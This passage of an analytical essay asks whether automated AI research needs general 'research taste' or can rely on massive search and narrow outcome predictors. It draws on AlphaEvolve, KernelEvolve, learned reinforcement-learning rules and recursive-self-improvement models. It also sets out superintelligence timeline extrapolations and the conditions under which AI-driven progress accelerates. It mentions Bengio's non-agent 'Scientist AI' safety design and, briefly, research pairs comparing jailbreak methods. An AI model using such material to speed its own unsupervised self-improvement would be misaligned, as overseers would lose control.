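| Median arrival of superintelligence | 2030.5 | 2028.9 |
| Probability of superintelligence before 2030 | 46% | 69% |

They call these results naive extrapolations, not forecasts. The substitution assumes that taste improves as much per index point at frontier companies as it does on small tasks with one GPU and a clear score. It also assumes that the rate since December 2025 will continue. Before then, a doubling took 15.7 points, about half the speed Kokotajlo assumes. Finally, it assumes that problem choice, which TasteVal does not test, improves as fast as experiment selection and interpretation. If problem choice lags, the results are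 closer to an upper bound.

The rate is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.1 to 8.8 points per doubling, which includes Kokotajlo's 8. Lifland, who had seen early results, raised his slope by about a tenth. Taking the measured rate at face value is equivalent to raising Kokotajlo's slope from 3 to about 5.2.

TasteVal and the AI Futures Model also measure taste in different units. TasteVal measures it by compute saved, and in the model, doubling experiment compute raises research effort by at most 57%. If doubling TasteVal's multiplier raises research effort by no more than that, the model's version of taste doubles every 7.1 points, which is close to what Kokotajlo already assumed. The doubling might instead count in full, because using half the compute on TasteVal also takes half the time. Frontier companies run many experiments at once, so the right conversion for them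 is probably between the two. Such a conversion could by itself remove much of the increase from 51% to 88%.

### A threshold without a separate term for taste

Economists have approached the same feedback loop from a different direction. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask when AI could keep speeding up its own progress with no growth in human labour or compute. They describe each link in the loop by an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. More efficient algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds research effort, and more effort improves the algorithms. The loop accelerates if

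$$\text{return to research} \times \text{effort from capability} \times \text{capability from efficiency} > 1.$$

The authors set the return to research at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and the inputs to research have both been roughly tripling each year. They set the last term at 6.5, because models have gained about 6.5 ECI points each time training compute rose by a factor of $e$ (about 2.718). The middle term must therefore exceed $1/6.5$, or about 0.154, which means each extra ECI point has to add about 15% to research effort. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to Opus 4.8 had made its research about 15% more productive.

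Their rough estimate of the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic staff reported in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive, at a point when its models had gained about 16 index points since early 2025, when the benefit was close to zero. Spreading a fourfold gain over 16 points gives

$$\frac{\ln 4}{16} \approx 0.09.$$

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. If so, the true value is even further below the threshold. But they expect the effect of each point to be growing, and an average over the whole period would not necessarily show a recent rise.

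They leave the modelling of research taste to future work. In their equations, better AI helps by making each unit of inference compute (the computing power that runs the AI researchers) do more research. Jaffe and Sherburn add a second channel, in which better taste makes each unit of experiment compute teach more. A doubling every 4.6 points is worth

$$\frac{\ln 2}{4.6} \approx 0.151$$

per index point. That is nearly the whole threshold, but it would be a mistake to add 0.151 to the earlier 0.09 and declare the threshold passed. Each channel counts only in proportion to the share of research spending that goes through it. If $K$ is the share spent on running AI researchers, $F$ the share spent on experiments that AI directs, and $\gamma$ the gain in a researcher's quality per index point, the condition becomes

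$$\gamma K + 0.151\,F > 0.154.$$

If a fully automated company splits its spending equally between the two and $\gamma = 0.2$, the total is 0.175 and progress accelerates. Cunningham and colleagues put $\gamma$ between 0.15 and 0.3, and a value above 0.21 is enough for acceleration under almost any split. But if a third of the spending still goes to people, the condition for acceleration holds only in the upper half of that range. In that case, it doesn't hold anywhere in the range once experiments take more than about 30% of total spending.

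Today's companies look more like the second case. They still employ people, and Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. So the extra channel makes acceleration plausible for a future company without human researchers, but it doesn't show that acceleration has begun. It may also count some gains twice, because staff who report a fourfold gain may already be including Claude's help in deciding what to run.

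The two models differ on how much better taste alone can achieve. If all spending goes to experiments and only taste improves, TasteVal's rate of 0.151 falls just short of Cunningham and colleagues' threshold of 0.154. In the AI Futures Model, the same rate produces a taste-only singularity in 88% of simulations. Much of the difference comes from how quickly ideas get harder to find. A lasting doubling of research effort eventually yields one doubling of algorithmic efficiency in Cunningham and colleagues' calibration, and about three in the AI Futures Model, where $\beta = 0.315$. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the AI Futures Model counts effort after allowing for diminishing returns to compute and labour, but a difference this large matters as much as any measurement of taste.

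### Averages and extrapolations

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher who discussed the AI Futures Model with its authors, questioned the way it averages taste over a company's staff. In the model, the best three researchers in a thousand contribute only about 1% of the company's total taste, even though each is nearly four times as good as the median. Kwa thought their real share is larger because they can set research directions for others. The authors replied that they had meant to replace the average but ran out of time. A more faithful version would have to track how much compute each person and each AI system controls. They also said the model does not really capture how human and AI taste might complement each other.

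The AI Futures Model averages research taste over the whole workforce, which matters for the view that a few people can go on supplying the judgement. If three people set the direction for a thousand AI agents, their taste affects every experiment, but the average gives them only the weight of three workers among about a thousand. The model therefore has no good way to represent a company with excellent human direction and automated execution, and its forecasts are not evidence that such a company would fall behind.

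Kwa also doubted the extrapolation beyond human ability. The model treats an AI nine standard deviations above the median researcher as having about 50 times the median's taste. No human is near that level, and Kwa said he had no idea whether such a researcher would find ideas 50 times better. The authors replied that the full model caps taste, so growth falls below the exponential curve in practice. They also cited a survey of 12 people, which they warned deserved little weight. In that survey, each standard deviation made about as much difference near the top of the human range as lower down.

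The reply is reasonable for AI slightly better than the best people, but the survey and the limit, which is another guess, give little evidence about AI at nine standard deviations. However, the condition $m > \beta$ doesn't require the curve to hold that far. It can be true for a few doublings and then fail, producing a burst of acceleration that fades.

### Why the models cannot rule out narrow tools

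In the AI Futures Model, AI taste depends only on effective compute. The original slope of that relationship came from how quickly AI had moved through the human range on a variety of measures, not from tests of whether AI could choose experiments. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* defines the model's capability index as a linear function of the logarithm of effective compute. General capability and taste therefore rise together in every simulation by construction, so the simulations are not evidence about whether a specialised system could have taste without general capability.

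TasteVal is evidence that research taste and general capability rise together among the general-purpose language models it tested. Jaffe and Sherburn did not test a narrow predictor trained on thousands of past experiments, so their trend does not show how such a system would perform.

The equations don't depend on where taste comes from. Suppose a company keeps its human researchers and gives them an outcome predictor that doubles the value of the experiments they choose. Taste doubles, and so does the growth rate of software efficiency. If the predictor never improves and $\beta = 0.315$, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas will cancel the gain after about three further doublings of software efficiency. For growth to accelerate, the predictor would have to improve by more than 0.315 doublings for each doubling of software efficiency. A general model might improve this fast more easily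 because it gets better whenever the company trains a new one. But a company could also retrain a predictor on each month's new experiments, and the equations don't determine how quickly that would improve its choices.

An earlier simulation by Lifland, *Pseudocode for the model*, defines taste in a way that suits narrow tools better. Ten research teams draw on a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with a known benefit and a known amount of work. A team with taste 10 looks at ten experiments picked at random and runs the one with the greatest benefit for the work involved. Taste here is just the ability to compare candidates, which an outcome predictor could supply. The simulation takes the pool of experiments and the definition of benefit as given, so it leaves out problem choice.

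Cunningham and colleagues separate the ability to improve algorithms from the broader capability that is useful in the wider economy, and show that the feedback loop in algorithmic progress can accelerate through the narrow ability alone. An AI that was very good at improving training efficiency could speed up its own development while remaining mediocre at most other work. They think it plausible that AIs doing research will be good at making progress that benchmarks can measure, but weaker at major breakthroughs or at what they call "vision" or "taste".

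A narrow loop can also stall. Suppose training a model takes two processes that each use 50 units of compute, and AI can improve only the first. Cutting the first to 5 units reduces the total from 100 to 55. Cutting it again to half a unit saves only 4.5 more, and no further improvement to it can bring the total below 50. Cunningham and colleagues call this pattern a growth spurt. The stall lasts until AI begins to improve the other process or researchers find a way to do without it. They expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, as in making a trained model run faster, and less where it takes many, as in designing new architectures. They also allow that a narrow system might happen to find a method that makes AI learn far more efficiently, which could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

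## The case that massive cheap search can replace taste

When trials are cheap and a program can score them, a company can try every idea instead of guessing which will work. The strongest form of the argument is that search can also beat expert judgement. Experts test only ideas that look sensible to them, so they miss good ideas that look foolish. A program that tries enough options will sometimes find one.

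### The Bitter Lesson

The classic statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019). Sutton argues that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit growing computing power have eventually beaten methods built on human knowledge of the problem. The chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive, deep search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in an understanding of the game. Much the same happened in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems based on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract.

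Sutton argues that researchers act as if the available compute were constant. If it were, adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a system. But compute gets exponentially cheaper, so far more of it becomes available over a period only a little longer than a typical project. The added knowledge helps at first, but then progress levels off, and the complications from that knowledge make the method harder to scale up.

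Sutton was writing about what researchers build into their systems, but his argument also applies to how they choose experiments. A researcher's feeling that one network design is more promising than another is much the same kind of human knowledge as a chess master's feeling for a position. If search made the chess master's intuition unnecessary, it might make the researcher's unnecessary too.

Sutton's argument is hard to extend this way because he gives learning as much credit as search. Go programs also learned a *value function*, an estimate of how good a position is, which helps the search ignore poor moves. A value function for experiments would be a kind of taste, even if no human had supplied it. *The Bitter Lesson* is therefore a better argument against copying human taste into machines than against machines having taste at all.

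The other difficulty is how long each trial takes and how much it costs. A chess program can examine a position in a tiny fraction of a second, and the rules determine who has won, whereas a training run may take a week. Cheaper compute makes a run of a given size cheaper, but AI companies also keep making their models bigger. If the compute needed for a full-size run grows as fast as the compute a company can afford, the number of full-size trials it can run doesn't rise.

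### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, searches for better computer programs. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe the division of labour as the human defining "What?" and the system figuring out "How?". The user supplies a working program, which can be very crude, and marks the parts that AlphaEvolve may change. The user also supplies an evaluator, a function that runs any candidate program and returns one or more scores. AlphaEvolve then repeats a loop:

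1. It draws an earlier program from a database, along with a few others to serve as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt, with any background material the user has provided.
3. A language model proposes an edit to the chosen program.
4. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
5. The new program goes into the database with its scores.

Novikov and colleagues illustrate this with a program that trains a small image classifier. The language model generates a comment that the network has only three blocks of layers, along with a proposal to double that to six and add weight decay, a penalty that keeps the network's parameters small. The evaluator would train the new network and measure its accuracy. If accuracy improves, later rounds can build on the change.

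AlphaEvolve keeps a varied population of programs, because a search that always edited the top scorer would soon be refining a single idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to encryption code, explains that the database balances a program's score against traits such as its length and complexity. An unusual program with a mediocre score can therefore survive long enough to lead to a better one.

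The 2025 version used two language models, a fast one to produce many proposals and a stronger one to produce occasional better ones. Its evaluator could also work in stages, giving every candidate a small test and running larger tests only on those that passed.

AlphaEvolve's best-known early result was a way to multiply two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications. The previous record of 49 came from Volker Strassen's 1969 algorithm. AlphaEvolve made 15 successive changes to the program that searched for the method. On a set of more than 50 open mathematical problems, it matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

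### Results on AI's own machinery

Novikov and colleagues also applied AlphaEvolve to the hardware and software that Google uses to build and run AI. Two of the tasks involved *kernels*, small programs that perform a basic operation, such as multiplying matrices, on a particular chip.

| Task | What the evaluator measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing up a matrix multiplication used in training Gemini | Running time on real chips | Kernel 23% faster on average, Gemini's training time 1% shorter |
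| Rewriting the low-level code for attention, a central operation in language models | Running time, with checks for correct output | 32% faster, plus 15% for the surrounding code |
| Assigning jobs to machines in data centres | Performance in a simulator built from past workloads | 0.7% of Google's computing resources recovered |

The matrix-multiplication result replaced a method that experts had designed, and it took days of automated experiments instead of months of engineering. However, the 23% kernel speedup reduced Gemini's training time by only 1%. This implies that the kernel took up only about 5% of training time, so no speedup of it could save more than that. To keep making progress, somebody has to keep finding new parts worth optimizing.

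A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reported that the system had become a regular tool for designing the company's next AI chips. In two days, it had also found better rules for managing a computer's cache, work that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models while improving the model's quality. Google DeepMind chose these examples as the most significant, so they don't show how often a search fails to find an improvement.

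One AlphaEvolve result is a good example of search finding what an expert would have passed over. According to Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, AlphaEvolve proposed a circuit "so counterintuitive yet efficient" that Google built it into its next generation of chips. An earlier circuit improvement, from 2025, is weaker evidence because Google's ordinary design software independently found the same saving.

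Most of these tasks have an unusually complete score. A kernel that gives the same output in less time is better, and nobody has to weigh the speedup against anything else. Faster kernels free up compute for experiments, but researchers still have to decide which experiments to run.

### A learned rule for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an AI system called an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. An *update rule* determines how the agent changes after each batch of experience. Researchers normally write these rules as equations, after much trial and error. In *Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (*Nature*, 2025), Oh, Kemaev and colleagues had a machine find one.

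They replaced the equations with a neural network whose settings start out random, so the rule is useless at first. The search space is every rule the network could express. The agents also make extra predictions with no assigned meaning, and the search determines what those predictions come to represent.

Many agents then learn at once, each in its own game but all using the same rule. The system measures how well they do, calculates how a slight change to the rule would have improved their performance, and makes that change. Each round therefore gives the search a direction, which is much more informative than a score alone.

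The search found the first version of the rule, Disco57, using 57 Atari games. It needed about 600 million steps of play in each game, or 34.2 billion in total, according to *GREMLIN* (2026), a follow-up that used less than a hundredth as much experience. Disco57 also worked in two sets of games not used in the search. Oh and colleagues then added those sets to the training games to produce a second rule, Disco103, and tested both rules on three further games. Across the benchmarks, the learned rules outperformed many human-designed ones, and they kept improving as the training games became more numerous and varied. Some of the agents' extra predictions tracked useful things, such as whether a large reward was coming.

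This case favours narrow search more than the others here, because the method that Oh and colleagues describe includes no language model and the result contributes to AI research itself. Nobody had to guess which equation to try next. But people decided that the update rule was worth searching for, which was a good choice of problem. They also designed the network that represents the rule and picked the games. The choice of games matters. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020), an earlier attempt by some of the same researchers, trained a rule only on toy environments, and that rule did no more than reasonably well on Atari.

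Video games also suit this method because they take little compute to run and produce a score automatically. A search for a better way to train frontier language models would need a frontier-size training run to confirm each promising rule.

### KernelEvolve

Meta has thousands of kernels to write, a problem that taste alone could not solve. Its advertising models run on several makes of chip, each new model brings new operations, and each combination of chip and operation may need its own kernel. *KernelEvolve* (2025), by a team at Meta, reports that an expert needs two to eight weeks to optimize one kernel for one type of chip.

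KernelEvolve searches the possible programs for a given operation. Its score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{running time of the standard version}}{\text{running time of the new version}},$$

or zero if the new kernel gives wrong answers or fails to run. A kernel that takes 4 milliseconds where the standard one takes 10 scores 2.5. Each candidate becomes a branching point in a tree. The system picks a promising candidate and asks a language model to modify it, and it can return to an earlier branch when progress stalls. It also runs diagnostic tools on each kernel. The language model therefore learns whether a slow kernel is waiting for data from memory or doing too much arithmetic, and can adjust its next attempt to fit.

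Meta says a search covers hundreds of alternatives for each kernel, and the *KernelEvolve* paper describes runs of up to thousands of steps. The resulting kernels ran between 1.25 and 17 times as fast as the standard versions. KernelEvolve produced correct kernels for all 250 problems in a public benchmark and for 160 operations on each of three types of chip.

The 17-fold gain came from one operation on Meta's own chip and is measured against general-purpose code, so it may partly reflect a weak starting point. KernelEvolve also raised the rate at which one advertising model handled requests on NVIDIA chips by more than 60%. This result is a better indication of how it compares with experts, because the model was already using highly optimized kernels.

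### Neural architecture search

Neural architecture search, which was popular in the late 2010s, shows what can make a search succeed. It uses a program to look for the best arrangement of operations inside a neural network. The first methods trained every candidate in full and used thousands of GPU-days. Later ones used increasingly elaborate strategies to choose candidates.

In *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, Li and Talwalkar (2019) tested how much elaborate search strategies contributed. They picked designs at random, trained each briefly and dropped the poor ones early. On a standard language task, this random search reached a perplexity (a measure of prediction error; lower is better) of 56.4, against a published 56.3 for ENAS, then a leading method. On a standard image task, its error rate was 2.85%, against 2.89% for ENAS. Another method, DARTS,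 beat random search with about the same compute, but by much less than earlier comparisons had suggested. A second version of random search, in which all the candidates shared one set of trained parameters, set a new record on the language task.

The search space explains much of this result, which seems to favor search without taste because a random picker has none. The programs filled in only a small building block of each network, which the system then repeated in an arrangement that people had mostly chosen in advance. In the language task, the block had eight nodes, each applying one of four simple functions that researchers already knew to work well. That allows $4^8 = 65{,}536$ assignments of functions to nodes, before counting the ways to connect the nodes, but a large share of them may be decent designs.

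The number of random picks a search needs depends on the share of designs that are good. If one design in 20 is good, 60 random picks have about a 95% chance of including a good one. If one in a million is good, it takes about three million picks to reach the same chance. Experts who design the search space well raise the share of good designs before the search begins.

*Can weight sharing outperform random architecture search?* (Bender, Liu and colleagues, 2020) compared efficient search with random search on progressively larger and harder image-recognition search spaces. The benefit of efficient search depended on the problem, but it did substantially better on some large, realistic tasks. Random search is a strong baseline in a small space full of good options, but it becomes weaker when people have done less to narrow the space beforehand.

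### The taste in the set-up

In every example, people decided what the program could vary and what counted as an improvement. The main objection to the case for search is that experts used their taste to make these decisions before the search began, so search hasn't replaced taste.

AlphaEvolve's matrix result fits this description well. Novikov and colleagues chose to evolve a program that searches for multiplication methods, instead of evolving the methods directly. They had the evaluator round every number to the nearest whole or half, which guaranteed an exact answer, and they told the language model to aim for such numbers. For some matrix sizes, they got better results by putting their own ideas into the starting program. The mathematicians Javier Gómez-Serrano and Terence Tao suggested most of the mathematical problems that yielded new results and advised on how to formulate them.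 *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), a later account of such work, notes that the user typically provides the evaluator.

Setting up a search can also take a long time. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematical discovery and spent many months discovering hidden constraints and adjusting the rewards until the system produced valid solutions. They worked out much of what they wanted only after seeing early results. For example, if a search for faster training scores each candidate on its first hour, the winner may be a setting that starts fast and then becomes unstable. Someone has to notice this, work out what went wrong and write a better score, which takes the same skill as interpreting any other experiment.

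Defenders of search can reply that such choices are few and that people can reuse them. KernelEvolve is the best evidence for this reply. It can score every kernel the same way, by whether the output is correct and how fast the kernel runs. When a new chip arrives, engineers give the system the chip's documentation and keep the rest of the set-up. Writing kernels by hand for the 480 tested combinations would take between 18 and 74 person-years, at two to eight weeks each. Many of those operations are probably simpler than the ones behind the two-to-eight-week estimate, but the system would save labor overall even if it took a lot of work to set up.

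The search loop is also easy to reuse. Google Cloud offers AlphaEvolve to businesses for their own data and problems. *CodeEvolve* (2025), a similar open-source system, matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks. But reusing the loop doesn't remove the need for taste, because each new customer still needs an evaluator, and a good one for a delivery company doesn't help with training a language model.

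The reply is therefore stronger when the next problem is similar to the last. Many problems in AI research could share a measure, such as training speed or prediction error on a fixed set of text. For those, a few people could set up searches that run for years. Other problems each need a new measure.

Even where the reply succeeds, it changes the original position, because if people make a few reusable choices and machines do everything else, people are still supplying taste, just less often. That is close to the fourth answer in the dispute, in which a few researchers direct narrow tools. A choice made only once can matter more than the thousands of trials that follow, because a mistake in the score misdirects all of them.

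### What the language model contributes

Another complication is that the most impressive recent systems rely partly on general models. AlphaEvolve uses Gemini to propose changes, and KernelEvolve can use Anthropic's Claude 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5 or Meta's own language models. These models have wide knowledge of programming and science, and their proposals are far from random.

Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve did clearly worse on matrix multiplication when it had only a small language model. It also did worse when they removed the evolution and had the model keep editing the original program. So both the search and the quality of the proposals contributed to its results.

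A comparison with FunSearch, AlphaEvolve's predecessor, suggests that better judgement can reduce the amount of search needed. FunSearch used small language models, gained nothing from larger ones and typically needed millions of proposals. AlphaEvolve benefits from the best models available and needs only thousands. The systems also differ in other ways, including how much information the model receives, so better models don't explain the whole reduction. Still, if a system needs a thousandth as many trials because its guesses are better, it relies more on judgement than its predecessor did.

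Before language models, people who built evolutionary systems had to specify by hand how a program could change. A language model removes that step because it has already learned, for instance, that weight decay often helps a network generalize. The model is general in the sense that it has broad knowledge. AlphaEvolve improved on an earlier AI system built specifically to find matrix-multiplication methods, which is some evidence that broad knowledge is useful even on a narrow problem.

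Wholly narrow systems have also succeeded, the learned update rule among them. In *Faster sorting algorithms discovered using deep reinforcement learning*, Mankowitz, Michi and colleagues (2023) found new sorting routines by turning the task into a single-player game and training a system to play it. As with the update rule, people first had to see that the problem could take that form.

The results of AlphaEvolve and KernelEvolve therefore don't show that a wholly narrow system is enough, or that research needs a general AI researcher. The language model in these systems only suggests edits and never picks the problem or the score, so a narrower model might be enough for that role. Meta is using the records of past searches to train smaller models that specialize in kernels, and says that these need fewer search steps as they improve. However, some of the training data comes from searches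 that general models carried out, so a specialized model could still have needed general models to train it.

### When a trial is a training run

The case for search so far is strongest where candidates can be checked quickly. Zitnik and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, contrast mathematics and program search, where checking takes almost no time or money, with biomedical research, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative. AI research covers much of the range between them, from timing a kernel, which is like checking mathematics, to testing a new training method at full scale, which is more like running a clinical trial.

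Novikov and colleagues think it feasible to spend about 100 compute-hours evaluating each AlphaEvolve candidate. Two thousand candidates would take 200,000 compute-hours, which a large company can afford. Time is a tighter limit because evolution builds each change on earlier ones. Fifteen successive changes, as in the matrix result, would take at least 62 days if each evaluation ran for 100 hours on one machine. Splitting each evaluation among many machines reduces the delay, but some experiments are harder to split.

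Engineers can also reduce the compute each trial needs. Li and Talwalkar's random search depended on stopping poor candidates early, and AlphaEvolve's staged tests serve the same purpose. These shortcuts work when early results predict final ones, but they would discard ideas that start slowly and the innovations that Epoch AI suspects help only at large scale. Deciding which small tests to trust is part of designing experiments. A company could save more compute by running only the candidates that an outcome predictor rates highly, but that would bring judgement back into the search.

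## The case that narrow predictors can supply taste

A researcher who chooses one experiment over another predicts that it will turn out better or that they will learn more from it. Banks use credit-scoring models to predict who will repay a loan, without needing those models to run the bank. Similarly, an outcome predictor, which forecasts how experiments will turn out, might supply much of the judgement that research needs without setting goals or managing a project.

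*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) makes the general case for such tools. Drexler expects companies to automate AI research piece by piece, with specialized systems for different tasks, until people mostly describe what they want and evaluate the results. He calls AI agents "useful products, not necessary components" of this process. Choosing experiments would be one service among many, and no single system would have to do a researcher's whole job.

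Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues propose a similar design for safety reasons in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). Their "Scientist AI" would not be an agent, and one of its three main uses would be to help build more advanced AI, which they consider a particularly dangerous job to give to agents. One way they would keep the system from acquiring goals is to train it on an objective that doesn't depend on its interactions with the real world. For an outcome predictor, that could mean scoring its forecasts against past results and never rewarding it for the company's progress.

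A predictor can rank the possible experiments, and a simple program can run the top-ranked one and feed back the result. Together they learn from the experiments they choose, although neither has a goal beyond the next run. Gwern Branwen's argument that agents beat tools because they choose their own data therefore has less force against this arrangement. Whether the two would choose well is harder to settle by argument and depends partly on what counts as a good choice.

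### Choosing the most informative test

If choosing well means learning as much as possible, there is an exact formula for it, much older than language models. Suppose a puzzle has several possible explanations with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and so on. The uncertainty, measured in bits, is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i.$$

A fair coin toss has 1 bit of uncertainty, and a choice among four equally likely explanations has 2. The *expected information gain* of an experiment is the average amount by which its result will reduce the uncertainty:

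$$\text{gain} = H_{\text{before}} - \sum_r P(r)\,H_{\text{after } r},$$

where $r$ runs over the possible results. The rule is to run the experiment with the largest gain.

The team whose model improved too slowly on new training data had four possible causes to consider, which were bad data, duplicate documents, the learning rate and a bug in the token-splitting code. If all four are equally likely, the team starts with 2 bits of uncertainty. It could train on a small sample of the new data cleaned by hand. The cause is bad data or duplicates if the problem disappears, and the learning rate or the bug if it persists. Either result leaves two possible causes, or 1 bit of uncertainty, so the team gains 1 bit of information from the test.

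Or the team could check the token-splitting code on text for which it knows the right output. One time in four, this finds the bug and leaves no uncertainty. Otherwise three suspects remain, so the gain is

$$2 - \left(\tfrac{1}{4} \times 0 + \tfrac{3}{4} \times \log_2 3\right) \approx 0.81.$$

The training run provides more information because it splits the possible causes evenly. But if the run takes a day and the code check takes an hour, the check yields 0.81 bits per hour and the run about 0.04, so the team should start with the check. If this code often has bugs, so that the chance of a bug is 70% and each other cause has a 10% chance, the check yields more information even before accounting for time, at 0.88 bits compared with 0.72 for the run.

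The formula organizes judgement more than it replaces it, because somebody still has to list the possible explanations, estimate how likely each one is and work out what each test would show. It also measures only how much is learned. If everyone is certain that a change will make a model 1% better, trying it yields no bits of information, but a company would still want to make the change.

### The Robot Scientist

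A program that chose experiments by a related method was competing with people in 2004. Ross King and his colleagues built the Robot Scientist to work out what yeast genes do, and described it in *Functional genomic hypothesis generation and experimentation by a robot scientist* (*Nature*, 2004).

Yeast makes certain amino acids through a series of chemical steps, and most steps need an enzyme that a gene encodes. If biologists delete one of these genes, the yeast can't complete that step, and it grows only if they feed it a substance that this step or a later one produces. If a gene might control any one of eight steps in a simple chain, biologists can start by feeding the mutant the substance that the fourth step produces. If the yeast grows, the gene controls one of the first four steps; otherwise, it controls one of the last four. Three tests of this kind are enough to find the step.

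Real experiments also differ in cost. According to *A review of active learning approaches to experimental design*, the program chose experiments to minimize the total cost of finding the genes. It controlled the laboratory equipment, recorded the results and updated its hypotheses, while people only maintained the machines and replaced supplies. King and colleagues found its choices competitive with human performance. It spent about a third as much as always running the cheapest experiment, and about a hundredth as much as choosing at random.

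King's team gave the program a detailed logical model of the genes and chemicals involved, from which it could derive what each hypothesis implied for each experiment. The 2004 test was to reconstruct parts of that model, so the team already knew the answers. A successor called Adam, which began work at the end of 2005, used gene databases and a fuller model of yeast metabolism to propose genes for enzymes that nobody had yet matched to a gene. Its developers report in *Towards Robot Scientists for autonomous scientific discovery* that it discovered new knowledge.

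Nobody has a comparable model of how duplicate documents or a new learning rate will affect a language model, so a predictor for AI research has to learn what usually works from past results. Existing predictors estimate how well an idea will do, not how much anyone would learn from trying it.

### Learning from published results

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) collected thousands of pairs of competing research ideas from conference papers, such as two methods for getting a chatbot to break its rules, to see whether a model could predict which idea in each pair worked better. They compared ideas only within the same paper, where the test conditions were most likely to be equal, and counted the idea that won on more benchmarks as the better one. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585. Every test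 pair included at least one idea published after GPT-4.1's knowledge cutoff, and human annotators checked the test set for errors.

Each system judged every pair twice, once in each order, and a pair was counted as correct only if both answers were right. Before training, GPT-4.1 got about half of the pairs right. With training and a tool that searched earlier papers, it got 77% right. Other leading models of the time did no better than guessing, even with the same search tool.

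Wen and colleagues also recruited 25 researchers in natural-language processing (NLP) and gave them 45 of the harder pairs, with five people judging each pair. The majority was right on 22, about the rate expected by chance, while the trained system was right on 29. Counting only the expert who turned out to be best on each topic, people were right on 27, two fewer than the system. The experts spent only about nine minutes on each pair and were reading summaries of other people's ideas, so they knew much less than researchers do when choosing their own next experiment.

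Another test used 33 comparisons from unpublished projects, some of which began with an AI system's idea. Other researchers had spent about 100 hours carrying out each idea. The predictor was right on 21 of the comparisons. Random guessing would do at least that well about one time in twelve, so the result is encouraging but far from conclusive.

Such a predictor does not need to be large. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan, 2026) took 11,488 pairs from public NLP leaderboards and trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters. Its accuracy rose from 20% to 77.1%, while GPT-5 without special training scored 61.1%. Here too, the model had to answer correctly in both orders, so guessing at random each time would score 25%.

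The small model did best when one idea was clearly better. Its accuracy was 86% on pairs with a medium gap in performance and 71% on close ones, which are probably more like the choices a competent team faces. On newer papers from other fields, such as speech synthesis and chemistry, it lost its lead and scored 45.7%, level with GPT-5. But one version, trained to give reasons, scored 67.5% on the pairs Wen and colleagues had collected, so the model hadn't merely memorized its own leaderboards.

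### Predictors inside a research agent

Accuracy on pairs is useful only if it leads to better research. *AI Research Preference Models* (Foster, Al Omari and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it does by putting a predictor inside a research agent at Meta.

The agent worked on 20 machine-learning tasks, with 24 hours on one GPU for each. It kept a record of the programs it had tried, took the best one so far and wrote 15 modifications of it. A language model, serving as the predictor, then compared the modifications in pairs in a knockout tournament, reading their plans and code alongside earlier programs and their scores. The agent ran only the winner. In a second version, the predictor first spent about five minutes on small pilot experiments, such as training on part of the data.

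| How the agent chose among 15 candidates | Average final score |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 |
| Predictor, by reasoning alone | 0.711 |
| Predictor, with pilot experiments | 0.729 |
| Running all 15 and keeping the best, with the extra time free | 0.748 |

A score of 1 matches the best published result when the benchmark appeared. The last row is an upper limit on what better choices at each step could achieve, since the extra runs would count against a real agent's budget. Reasoning alone captured about 40% of the possible improvement, and pilot experiments about 70%. Both versions reached the random chooser's final score after about 15 hours. But on a randomly chosen task, a run with either predictor beat a run without one only about 59% of the time, and the confidence intervals barely exclude 50%.

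Foster and colleagues used a separate set of past runs to study what makes the predictions accurate. GPT-5 picked the better of two candidates 65% of the time by reasoning alone and 79% after five minutes of pilot experiments. Four hours of pilots raised this only to 84%. Across three models, predictions were more accurate when the reasoning cited earlier results (68% against 62%) and less accurate when it discussed network design (65% against 67%). Evidence from the project seems to be a better guide than general opinions about network design.

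Even a weaker predictor can speed up an agent. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports an accuracy of only 61.5% on 18,438 pairs. Yet the paper's agent, which predicts first and then checks by running code, converged six times as fast as agents that ran everything, and performed 6% better.

These systems partly search as well as predict, because pilot experiments are small trials and the agent still runs its chosen candidate to check the prediction. The predictor with pilots also has to write and run code, and decide which simplified version of an experiment will be informative. That is closer to a researcher's job than ranking descriptions is, but it is still bounded, because the task and its score are fixed in advance.

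### Predicting influence

In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) use citations as a substitute for feedback on whether an idea mattered, because that feedback is slow. They matched papers by field and date into 720,341 pairs and trained models to pick the more heavily cited paper from titles and abstracts. Their best model was right on 82.7% of test pairs, up from 69.7% before training.

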